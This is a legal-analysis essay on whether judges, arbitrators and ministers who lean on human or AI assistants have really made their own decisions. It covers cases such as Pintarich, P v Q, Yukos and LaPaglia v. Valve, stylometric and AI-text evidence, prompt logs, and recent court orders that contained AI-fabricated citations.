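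The High Court's rule is workable, and a minister who skims 213 pages may understand a case less well than one who studies a good summary. But the rule works better for facts than for pleas for mercy. A summary can report that a child wants her father to stay, but her letter may be the most persuasive thing in the file. By taking the case himself, the minister also deprived McQueen of his appeal to the tribunal, without having to read anything McQueen had sent.

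The minister signed reasons stating that he had considered the documents McQueen submitted. The High Court of Australia said that nobody should now accept this statement as accurate, but it upheld the decision. The court requires the reasons a minister adopts to represent why he reached the decision. An untrue account of what he read does not break that rule, but it falsely reassures the person affected about how closely he looked at the case.

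### What makes a summary good enough?

Together, the Australian cases require a summary to be accurate and to cover everything that matters, including the force of the applicant's arguments. They also come close to requiring that the material be suitable for summary. *Carrascalao* warned that summarising an argument is riskier than summarising a fact, and some material, such as photographs, may not be suitable for summary.

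The third condition is that the decider should be able to consult the original. The minister in McQueen had the whole file, with references showing where to find each point. Five of the High Court judges held that if a briefing tells the minister to look at a document, the minister must at least consider doing so. The other two thought that even this could be unnecessary when the unread document adds nothing important. No judge said that a missing original would by itself invalidate a decision, but without it the minister cannot check the summary.

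Suppose a man in McQueen's position sends the minister 200 pages. Page 147 is a hospital letter saying that his daughter needs a kidney transplant and that he is the only compatible donor. The briefing says, "The applicant's daughter has kidney disease and wants him to remain in Australia." The minister studies the briefing for an afternoon, gives some weight to the daughter's illness, and refuses because of the man's violent record. If the minister had known about the transplant, he would have let the man stay.

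The briefing was accurate and the minister had the original on his desk, but the briefing left out something important. Spending another afternoon on the briefing would not have helped, and he had no particular reason to turn to page 147 of the original. He exercised independent judgment, but the case he considered was weaker than the one the man had made.

A court would probably set the decision aside. The man would have to show that the letter was so important that a minister unaware of it had not really considered his case. He has a good chance, because he knows what he sent and can compare it with the briefing once he gets a copy. If the missing fact were in a government report he had never seen, he might not discover the omission. Omissions are also hard for the minister to notice, since nothing in the briefing is wrong.

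The 1938 *Morgan* ruling suggests a better safeguard. If the department had shown the man its briefing before the minister decided, he would have seen at once that it left out the transplant. This takes time and would not suit emergencies, but it would have corrected the mistake before the decision and spared him a lawsuit.

### Can there be a decision if nobody made up their mind?

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest that he had asked it to waive. In December 2014 he received a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, he borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him he still owed most of the interest.

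The officer handling Pintarich's request had typed some details into a computer system that produced letters from templates, and had not read the letter before it went out. He said he had only meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much interest.

Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) ruled for the tax office, though they agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. They reasoned that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter did not reflect a decision to waive it. The majority conceded that this might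 seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. The officer had the authority to waive the interest, the request was in front of him, and he had meant to send a letter. To Kerr, this was no different from dictating a letter, getting it back with an error and signing it unread. If agencies could disown such letters, nobody could safely rely on what they sent. Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare, because automated systems were already making decisions without "human mental processes", sometimes with express permission from Parliament.

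The majority accurately described what people do when they decide, but its test let the tax office benefit from its own officer's failure to read. In *Carrascalao*, the people harmed by a decision used the minister's lack of thought to overturn it. Kerr's approach could protect people in both situations, because an agency would have to stand by what it issues until a court sets it aside, and the person affected could still complain that nobody had considered the case. The tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision, but an invalid one. It chose not to.

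*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) asks, in light of the case, whether traditional doctrines still suit the digital age. The officer in Pintarich's case used a system that only filled in a template. An official who uses a language model to write whole letters has much more text to check, and more chances to send out a conclusion that nobody reached. The majority's view still stands because in October 2018 Australia's High Court declined to hear Pintarich's appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

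## How can anyone prove that the assistant decided?

The tax officer in *Pintarich* explained what he had and had not decided, and his explanation helped his own agency. An arbitrator or judge accused of letting an assistant decide has no such reason to explain, and the law rarely forces them to. Losing parties have had to argue from the evidence available to them, mainly the bills and the wording of the decision.

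### Rules that keep the evidence out of reach

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that a decision-maker did the job properly unless there is strong evidence otherwise. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the US Supreme Court required "clear evidence to the contrary" before courts could find that public officials had failed in their duties. The presumption of judicial integrity in *Cojocaru* has much the same effect in Canada. In arbitration, Vlas (2021), the Advocate General who advised the Dutch Supreme Court in *Yukos*, put the burden of proof on the party alleging the breach. He conceded that proving such facts is "never easy", but thought the difficulty justified because the accusation is serious and courts should be slow to annul awards.

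The accusation is serious, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence before finding against an arbitrator. But some other rules stop a party from looking for that evidence, and the seriousness of the accusation is a weaker reason for doing so.

American law restricts questioning officials about their reasoning. In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary in *Morgan* should not have been questioned in this way. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained that such questioning of a judge would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that officials deserved the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed an exception. A party may question officials who have made formal findings, but only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The exception is hard to use because the party often needs the officials' answers to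 make that showing.

The secrecy of deliberations also protects judges and arbitrators from having to disclose how they reached a decision. P met this obstacle in January 2017, two weeks before the High Court heard P's application to remove the two arbitrators.

### The disclosure ruling in *P v Q*

P asked the two arbitrators for the instructions they or the chairman had sent to the secretary, his replies, and everything they had written or received about his role. Lawyers on both sides found no case in which an English court had ordered an arbitrator to produce documents for a challenge of this kind. Popplewell refused to make such an order and said one would be right only "in the very rarest of cases, if ever".

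Under his ruling, the applicant must show that the challenge has a real prospect of success and that the documents are strictly necessary to decide it fairly. Even then, a court will normally refuse to order disclosure if the arbitral institution has already refused it, or if the parties agreed to keep the documents confidential. The LCIA rules, which P had accepted, make deliberations confidential.

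Popplewell relied on *Locabail* (2000), in which the English Court of Appeal held that nobody challenging a judge for bias may cross-examine the judge or demand the judge's documents. He thought arbitrators needed the same protection. People who decide cases must be free to explore ideas that they later drop, and they will be less free to do so if a party may later read their notes. They would also discuss cases aloud instead of in writing, so requiring disclosure would leave fewer records of how they decided. Documents can mislead without context, so arbitrators would have to testify as well. After hostile cross-examination by one side, an arbitrator would find it hard to look impartial when the case resumed.

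P's lawyers tried to separate the substance of the deliberations from the process. They wanted to know who had written the first draft, how long it was and how quickly the co-arbitrators had replied. Popplewell held that the answers were all part of the deliberations. His definition also covers the choice of a date to meet, the way a judge arranges the files and a request for a status update. The chairman had explained his misdirected email as a request of that kind.

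In the disclosure ruling, Popplewell treated the arbitrators' process as part of their function, and therefore as secret. This fits awkwardly with his judgment days later on removing the arbitrators, which distinguished process from function. The two positions do not contradict each other, since the ruling concerned what arbitrators must reveal and the judgment concerned what they may do. But together they gave P a right to each arbitrator's independent judgment and almost no way to find out whether P had received it. P had also applied to an American court for evidence, under a statute that lets US courts assist foreign proceedings. Popplewell would not wait for the result, and wrote that an order for disclosure there would not give him any relevant assistance.

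The *Yukos* tribunal refused, on grounds of confidentiality, to describe the work of its assistant, Martin Valasek. Živković recounts in *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* that Russia took the refusal as an admission that Valasek had taken part in the deliberations. Popplewell's broad definition of deliberations helps explain why the refusal proved so little. If deliberations include scheduling and status updates, Valasek could have been involved in them without ever saying who should win. Vlas also saw no error in the Hague court's decision not to hear Valasek as a witness, since it was for that court to interpret what Russia had offered to prove.

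### What can time records show?

Parties to an arbitration can often see the tribunal's bills. The arbitrators in *P v Q* also gave figures in their letters to the LCIA, so the court could see how many hours each person spent on the three disputed decisions.

| Decision | Secretary | Chairman | The two co-arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record sharing | 9 | 8.6 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Refusal to suspend the case | 14 | 10 | 2 and 4.75 |
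| Document production | 33 | 45 | 10 and 13.5 |

P argued that the secretary's hours were so high, compared with the arbitrators', that he must have been doing their job. Popplewell called the comparison with the chairman misconceived, because P did not claim that the chairman had worked too little. If the chairman's hours were enough to decide the case, the time the secretary spent "tells one little". The secretary could also have properly spent that time assembling the background and both sides' arguments, which the decisions set out in detail. The co-arbitrators said in their own defence that they would probably have spent just as long on the drafts if the chairman had written them alone.

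Popplewell also thought that the chairman's hours strongly corroborated his statement that he had made the decisions himself. That seems generous, because the chairman recorded the hours himself. If the record is accurate, it shows that he had enough time to decide, but not how he used that time.

The gap was larger in *Yukos*. In the second phase of the case, which ran through the hearing on the merits and the drafting of the awards, Valasek billed 2,625 hours and the arbitrators an average of 1,661 each, according to Puertas and Álvarez. He had billed 381 hours in the first phase. Russia argued that administrative work could not account for Valasek's time, because the tribunal's two secretaries had billed 5,232 hours between them. His fees came to €970,562. *The Fourth Man*, a 2017 blog post about the dispute, puts his bill at about ten times the annual salary of a US Supreme Court clerk.

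The Court of Appeal answered that organising the material in such a large case takes a lot of time, and rejected Russia's description of that work as "precise but simple handiwork". The answer is fair but incomplete. Valasek's hours are good evidence that he did far more than the liaison work the tribunal had introduced him to do, but the court was willing to assume that anyway. The hours could not show whether he had written up the arbitrators' conclusions or supplied them.

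The arbitrators' own hours weaken Russia's case. An average of 1,661 hours is about 40 weeks of full-time work, which is ample time to read and test awards of some 600 pages. Time records help a challenger most when they show that the decision-maker had too little time, as in *Carrascalao*, where an Australian minister had at most 43 minutes for two visa files. A party who suspects abdication should therefore compare the decision-maker's hours with the time needed to read the case, and pay less attention to the assistant's hours.

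### What can writing style show?

Because the tribunal would not describe Valasek's work, Russia turned to two linguists, Chaski and Daelemans. They used stylometry, which means inferring who wrote a text from measurable habits of style. The method works in roughly these steps:

1. The analyst collects texts that each candidate certainly wrote.
2. The analyst chooses features that writers seldom control on purpose, such as how often they use "upon" or "which", where they put commas and how long their sentences run.
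3. A statistical model finds the combination of features that best separates the candidates.
4. The analyst tries the model on other texts by the same people, to see how often it is wrong.
5. The analyst divides the disputed text into passages, and the model matches each one to the candidate whose habits it most resembles.

The classic success in identifying an author by word use is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the disputed *Federalist* papers, essays from the 1780s supporting the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison hardly used it. From many small differences like this, Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison had almost certainly written the disputed essays.

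An arbitral award is harder to analyse because several people edit it and much of it paraphrases the parties' submissions. An arbitrator's earlier awards are the obvious samples for comparison, but an assistant may have helped to write those too, so the style they show could be partly the assistant's. The method also tends to pick the best match among the candidates, even if the real author is not one of them.

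In *Yukos*, the linguists compared the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. They concentrated on the chapters about preliminary objections, liability and damages. Puertas and Álvarez report that both experts were more than 95% certain of their results. Chaski found that Valasek had written at least 60% to 70% of these chapters, and Daelemans at least 41%. Both figures are minimums, so both can be right, but the gap between them suggests that the result depends a good deal on the method. *The Fourth Man* notes that an opposing expert criticised Chaski's work.

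The tribunal's chairman, Yves Fortier, denied the allegation outside the Dutch case, when Venezuela tried to disqualify him from another arbitration. He stated that Valasek "did not write the tribunal's reasoning and conclusions". *The Fourth Man* objects that no part of the awards is labelled "reasoning" or "conclusions", so the statement does not reveal who drafted which pages. But Fortier may have meant it as a plain denial that Valasek wrote any of the reasoning, in which case it conflicts with both linguists. The Hague court never had to decide whether Fortier or the linguists were right.

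As the court pointed out, style cannot show on whose authority someone wrote a text. A chairman who dictates every conclusion by telephone and leaves the wording to an assistant will produce pages entirely in the assistant's style. If the chairman instead follows the result an assistant recommends in a one-page memo, but writes the whole award himself, stylometry will attribute none of it to the assistant.

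Researchers have applied the technique to larger collections of legal writing. Malcolm Langford, Daniel Behn and Runar Lie used it in *Computational Stylometry* (2020) to predict who had written investment arbitration awards. In *Judicial Ghostwriting* (2011), Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon studied US Supreme Court opinions without needing samples of the clerks' writing. They measured how much each justice's use of common words varied, on the theory that a justice who relies on a changing group of clerks will write less consistently than one who writes alone. Most of the justices then sitting varied significantly more than their predecessors, which Rosenthal and Yoon took as a sign that justices had delegated more of the writing as their staffs grew. This inference is plausible for the court as a whole and agrees with what historians know about clerks, but it does not identify any case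 in which a clerk chose the winner.

### How far should authorship shift the odds?

Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Heavy drafting by an assistant is likely if the arbitrators let the assistant decide, but also fairly likely if they supervised the assistant properly. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

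An observer initially believes that arbitrators abdicate in one case in ten and supervise the drafting in the other nine, so the odds of abdication are 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, the observer uses Bayes' rule to revise these odds, multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the arbitrator abdicated divided by its probability if the arbitrator supervised the drafting.

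If an assistant writes most of the text in 90% of the cases of abdication and 60% of the supervised ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Knowing that the assistant wrote most of the text then raises the odds of abdication from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 14%. An obvious error left in the signed award raises the probability much more, because a careful reader would usually have removed it.

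| Evidence | Probability under abdication | Probability under supervised drafting | Likelihood ratio | Probability of abdication afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10% |
| Heavy drafting by the assistant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| An obvious error left unchanged | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |

The 14% figure is already based on the assumption that the assistant certainly wrote most of the text, so better stylometry could not raise it. This supports the Hague court's decision to assume heavy drafting by Valasek and move on. Even if the linguists were right about every page, Russia would not have been much closer to proving who decided.

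The weak point in this argument is the assumption that 60% of careful tribunals let an assistant write most of the text. *The Fourth Man* quotes an expert opinion that George Bermann, a law professor at Columbia, gave in the American proceedings over the *Yukos* awards. He said that a "powerful consensus" forbids secretaries to draft the substantive parts of an award. He relied on a 2015 survey in which more than 87% of respondents opposed letting secretaries draft those parts or even discuss the merits with the arbitrators. If the share is only 10%, the likelihood ratio rises to 9 and the probability of abdication to 50%. Nobody seems to know the true share. The blog post expresses doubt that respondents to such surveys are entirely candid, and people may do things that they disapprove of in a questionnaire.

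The estimate for errors is fragile too. A losing party will search the whole award for mistakes, and even a careful tribunal may leave one somewhere in 600 pages. If 30% of careful tribunals would leave an error, finding one raises the probability of abdication to at most 27%, even if every tribunal that abdicates leaves one. The kind of error therefore matters. A wrong date is easy to miss, but a tribunal that applies a clause from a different contract, as in *DJP*, has probably not checked its text against the case.

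Some challengers have had evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the decision-maker had supervised the assistant properly. Živković quotes the ruling in *Sacheri v Robotto*, in which Italy's Supreme Court agreed with Sacheri. The arbitrators had said they were able to decide only technical construction problems. The court concluded that they had left the final decision to the lawyer who drafted it, since they "could not critically examine" his text. In Louisiana, the prisoners had the court's minutes, the list of standard rulings and the letters of the lawyer who had used those rulings. Neither challenge needed a linguist or a time sheet, but both depended on insiders who had said or written down what was happening, and few insiders do that.

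### Can anyone tell that an AI system wrote the reasons?

If the assistant is a language model, a losing party may try software that claims to detect AI-written text. Detectors look for statistical differences between human and machine writing, much as stylometry looks for differences between two people's writing. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of low accuracy. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays written for an English-language examination. On average, they wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated. Such errors would be a particular problem in international arbitration, where many arbitrators work in a second language.

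The best detectors have since improved a great deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on texts of many kinds and lengths. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and it was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. Even a 0.5% rate would cause trouble if a party tested an award paragraph by paragraph. In an award of 451 paragraphs, the length of the one in *DJP*, the detector would wrongly flag about two on average, and the losing party would naturally build its case on them.

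Accuracy figures for purely human or purely machine text also don't cover the most likely situation, in which a judge and a model have both worked on the reasons. A detector could then point to the wrong judge. It might flag the whole text of a judge who wrote every argument herself and asked a model only to improve the English, yet find nothing in the text of one who asked the model who should win, accepted the answer and rewrote it in his own words. A model can also imitate a judge's published opinions, which would mislead a stylometric test that compared the new text with them. As more judges use AI, their recent writing will become a less reliable sample of how they write unaided.

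Even a perfect detector would establish only who wrote the words, so the calculation for assistants applies here too, and its result is worse for the challenger if AI drafting becomes normal. Once careful and careless judges both use a model for most first drafts, the likelihood ratio approaches 1, and proof of AI authorship is almost no evidence of who decided. Proof of AI use would still matter if the rules forbade it or the judge had denied it, because it would establish a breach or a false statement. Leftover AI text, such as a chatbot's closing remark in a signed ruling, is better evidence of abdication, for the same reason as any other obvious error.

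### What could logs prove?

A human assistant and a judge can settle a case in a conversation that leaves no trace, but a judge who uses a language model normally has to type or upload something, which the system can store. Three kinds of record could be useful. A prompt log contains what the judge asked, what the model answered and when. A version history shows how the draft changed and who changed it. Access records show who opened which documents and for how long.

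Prompt logs could help establish on whose authority a text was written, which the linguists in *Yukos* could not do. One judge's log might show that she opened both sides' submissions in the morning. At noon she told the model that the claim failed because the claimant had given notice too late, and asked for draft reasons that addressed the claimant's waiver argument. It might also show that she rejected the model's first answer on waiver and rewrote it. Another judge's log might show that he uploaded the file, asked who should win and signed the result. The two final texts could be identical, so analysing their style would not reveal this difference.

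Access records can be strong evidence even without the prompts. In *Carrascalao*, the times of two emails and two signatures helped the visa holders more than any analysis of the minister's prose could have. Suppose a judge signs a 60-page AI draft four minutes after it first appears, and this happens in 20% of cases of abdication but only 0.2% of supervised ones. The likelihood ratio is 100, which raises the probability of abdication from 10% to about 92%. These numbers are also invented, and the judge might have an innocent explanation, such as having studied a nearly identical draft the day before. The version history could confirm or disprove that explanation.

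These records don't fully show how a judge reached a decision. A judge may open a document without reading it, or read the evidence on paper and appear never to have looked at it. A judge who asks for reasons in favour of the claimant may have thought about the case for a week or acted on a hunch. A judge who knows that the system is recording can also leave files open and make a few cosmetic edits, or use a private account outside the court's control. A good log would therefore detect carelessness more reliably than dishonesty, though carelessness is probably more common.

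A losing party also cannot use these records if it cannot see them. Under the ruling in *P v Q*, an English court would almost certainly refuse to order an arbitrator to produce prompt logs. Popplewell protected any document that a decision-maker creates in order to decide, and expressly included files arranged electronically. Arguing that the model is not a member of the tribunal would not help, because the secretary was not one either. The same would apply to version histories and access records, because they would reveal information about first drafts and speed of reply, which Popplewell refused to let P ask about.

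Some of his reasons are weaker for a model than for a secretary. He worried that documents would mislead without the conversations around them, but a judge's exchanges with a model are usually recorded in full. His fear of a chilling effect applies fully to a model and may be stronger. A judge who tests a bad idea on a model leaves a word-for-word record of it, and might stop testing ideas if the losing side could later read that record.

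P had proposed that the arbitrators black out their actual deliberations and that a judge settle any dispute about the redactions in private. Popplewell did not take up this compromise. A neutral reviewer could similarly inspect AI logs in private and report only whether the arbitrator had opened the submissions and changed the draft before signing. The parties would have to agree to this before the case began. Even the two arbitrators' lawyer accepted that a court could order disclosure if the parties had expressly provided for it and the arbitrators had agreed. The agreement would also have to require the tribunal to keep the logs, because a reviewer cannot inspect deleted ones. Litigants in court cannot make such an agreement with their judge, so a legislature or the court itself would have to make the rule.

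## What has happened when the assistant was an AI system?

Outsiders cannot see judges' prompt logs, so most information about how judges use AI comes from the judges themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed US federal judges in December 2025, writing to 502 chosen at random from 1,738 and receiving 112 responses. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%).

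Few judges reported uses closer to the decision. Of the 110 who answered this question, 4.5% said they used AI to "inform decisions", 1.8% to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 1.8%, or two judges, to "make decisions". The questionnaire did not explain what making a decision with AI meant, so those two may have meant something as minor as scheduling. Two answers are also too few for a good estimate. If the respondents were typical, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 6.4%, or from four to about 110 of the 1,738 judges. But they may not have been typical, because two months earlier a senator had demanded explanations from two judges for errors in their orders, which gave judges who relied heavily on AI some reason not to reply.

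Some judges also wrote that they did not know whether their staff used AI. One judge used no AI tools but received research from a spouse who did. Another judge's law clerk tested an AI tool on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, while about a quarter had no official policy. A judge may therefore edit a clerk's draft without knowing that a model wrote part of it, much as the co-arbitrators in *P v Q* approved drafts without asking who had helped the chairman.

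### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia, who bought computer games, claimed that Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, had overcharged him by abusing a monopoly. An arbitrator heard his claim with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024 and ruled for Valve. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award on 7 January 2025, 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas and New Year in between.

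LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate the award. His lawyer made three complaints in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025): the arbitrator had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

The evidence for this was circumstantial. During breaks in the hearing, the arbitrator had said that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and that he had once used ChatGPT to save time on an article about an aviation club. The award also contained statements that, according to the petition, nobody had put in evidence. One was about a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, another was about Chinese competition, and a third was that the games platform Roblox was innovating with "horror elements". A law clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyers asked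 ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy and incoherence suggested AI.

That answer is almost worthless as evidence, because ChatGPT is not a purpose-built detector and the faults it listed are common in hurried human writing. The petition also called the Roblox statement untrue, arguing that Roblox is a children's game without horror. But Roblox hosts games made by its users, and some popular ones, such as *Doors*, are horror games.

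LaPaglia's complaint about the missing evidence was stronger. If the arbitrator relied on facts that neither side had presented, the parties had no chance to answer them, whether he found them with a chatbot, a search engine or his own memory. The award also never ruled on LaPaglia's separate claim about a defective game, although he had testified about it and Valve had cross-examined him. In the petition, LaPaglia blamed this omission on the combining of claims. The omission resembles the one in *DJP*, where the tribunal overlooked an argument. It is stronger evidence than any awkward phrase that the arbitrator had not fully considered the case, but it would not prove that an AI system had decided it.

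Morrow argued that the contract promised a neutral arbitrator who would give written reasons, and that a court must vacate an award if someone or something else decides the case. She cited *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because an unqualified "imposter" had sat on the panel and nobody could tell whether he had influenced the others. If that reasoning applied to AI, LaPaglia would not have to prove influence, which Russia had failed to prove in *Yukos*. But the imposter, unlike a chatbot, was a voting member of the panel. LaPaglia also still had to prove that the arbitrator had used a chatbot.

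Valve replied that the petition's only evidence was the clerk's question to ChatGPT. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who had represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for filing a brief with citations fabricated by AI. The petition itself wrongly attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, traced the words to what appears to be an editor's annotation in an old volume of case reports.

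The judge dismissed the case in December 2025 without discussing AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that she lacked jurisdiction because the petition raised no question of federal law and the sum at stake did not reach the $75,000 that federal courts otherwise require. LaPaglia's original claims relied on federal antitrust law, but under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), a federal court asked to vacate an award cannot base its jurisdiction on the dispute behind it.

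U.S. law therefore remains unsettled on whether an arbitrator who lets AI decide has exceeded his powers. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that he doubted a single fabricated citation would be enough to overturn an award, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. The American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrator decided LaPaglia's case, now openly offers a service close to what LaPaglia complained of. In small construction disputes decided on documents, its "AI Arbitrator" assesses the evidence and drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews and then issues. Because the parties choose this process, they can hardly object that software wrote the draft, though they could still object if the human had not reviewed it.

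### Two judges withdraw their orders

On 22 July 2025, lawyers in two unrelated American cases told federal judges that their recent orders contained material that did not match the record. Both judges removed the orders from the public docket the next day.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a suit by investors against CorMedix, a drug company. In a letter to the judge, Grassley (2025), the senator who chaired the Judiciary Committee, alleged that the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants, about CorMedix's manufacturing and its readiness for approval, that were not in the sources it cited. He also alleged that the opinion quoted words that were not in the decisions it cited, and said that other courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. Invented statements by a company are especially serious in this kind of case, which usually depends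 on what the company told investors.

Neals (2025) answered that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual review. In August he issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss the case. He acknowledged in a footnote, which did not mention ChatGPT, that he had issued a preliminary draft by mistake. The unchanged result is some evidence that the false material had not determined it. But a judge who has already published a conclusion may find it hard to approach the question afresh, as Chief Justice Menon warned about arbitrators who start from an earlier award.

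The errors in Mississippi were worse. Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two officials in roles in which nobody had sued them. It attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. When the state pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that still carried the original date. He refused to restore the first version to the docket and described the mistakes as "clerical".

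Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". He blamed "a lapse in human oversight", saying that an early draft had gone out in place of the final one. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft before he sees it, and staff to attach a printed copy of each case cited.

In their letters, both judges explained how the drafts had escaped review, but neither said whether he had chosen the result before his assistant turned to AI, or whether he had read the draft that went out in his name. If a judge had not read the draft, his order resembled the unread letter in *Pintarich*. Better citation checks would have caught the fake cases, but they would not ensure that the judge had made up his own mind.

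### The Fifth Circuit removes the judge

Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the Mississippi law, and the state appealed to the federal Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Two months before ruling, the court told the lawyers to be ready to argue about moving the case to another judge, News From The States reported.

On 22 October 2026 the appeals court vacated the injunction and ordered that the case go to a different judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the majority's reasons. The first order contained fabricated parties, facts and quotations, and the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. The majority also thought Judge Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. A local news site had questioned the nonexistent case in July 2025.

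Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job". Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes Smith accusing the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law to suit a policy agenda. But the appeals court did not find that AI had decided the case, and it relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose.

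Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That approach favours the party attacking the order, because the party defending it would have to show that the false material made no difference, whereas in *Yukos* the burden of proof lay on Russia. The ruling does not settle which approach is right, because the majority also found errors of law, which are an ordinary reason to vacate an injunction.

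Removing a judge from a case is much rarer. The Fifth Circuit has two tests. Under the first, the court considers whether the judge would struggle to set aside earlier views, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work would have to be repeated. The second is whether an objective observer might question the judge's impartiality. The panel found both tests were met. Under either one, the way a judge responds to an error can matter as much as the error. Neals corrected his opinion and acknowledged the mistaken filing in a footnote, while Wingate put an old date on his correction and kept the original from public view. The appeals court could read the first version only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

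The court imposed no sanction on Wingate, although American judges often fine lawyers who file fabricated citations. The teachers, students and organisations that had sued lost their injunction, so the state could enforce the law again while the case continued. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

### Can a litigant sue a judge for letting AI decide?

In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), Phillips sued the state judge in his case, alleging that she had relied "wholly" on AI to issue a ruling. American law protects judges from damages claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lacked any jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling produced without human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated the whole decision had acted without jurisdiction.

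The federal court in Nevada dismissed Phillips's suit in August. The court explained, as quoted in Reason, that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the complaint arose from a case pending before the judge. Immunity depends on the kind of act a judge performed, not on how much thought went into it. Phillips's argument resembled the majority's view in *Pintarich* that there is no decision without a mental process. The Nevada ruling is closer to Justice Kerr's dissent, which looked at what the official had outwardly done.

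This seems right as a rule about immunity. Otherwise a losing party could sue any judge by alleging that the judge had not thought about the case, and judges would have to testify about their reasoning to defend themselves. But immunity does not make the alleged conduct lawful. Phillips could still raise the allegation on appeal or in a disciplinary complaint, and the federal court never examined whether it was true.

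### Argentina and Colombia consider whose reasoning it was

Courts outside the United States have come closer to addressing delegation. In 2025 a judge in the Argentine province of Chubut convicted a man of robbery in a judgment that still contained part of a chatbot's reply. The reply said that a numbered section was now re-edited, without citations, and ready to copy and paste. In October of that year, an appeal court in Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

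The leftover sentence shows that the judge had asked a chatbot to rework at least one section of his reasons, but not whether the chatbot supplied the argument or only tidied the judge's own. The appeal court treated this uncertainty as a defect in the judgment, because without knowing how much the chatbot had contributed, it could not trace the reasoning that led the judge to convict. It also stressed that a judge may not delegate the decision to AI.

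The presumption of judicial integrity in *Cojocaru* weighs against the Argentine approach. That approach is easier to defend in a criminal case, where the state must justify a conviction and the defendant cannot find out what the judge typed. Applying it to every trace of AI would be harsh, because a judge who used AI only to make sentences clearer could leave the same words behind.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had decided that a health insurer must cover an autistic child's treatment without the usual charges. He asked ChatGPT several questions about the case and copied the answers into his judgment. The Constitutional Court considered whether he had let the chatbot replace him and so violated the right to due process. It found that he had not, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting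 ChatGPT.

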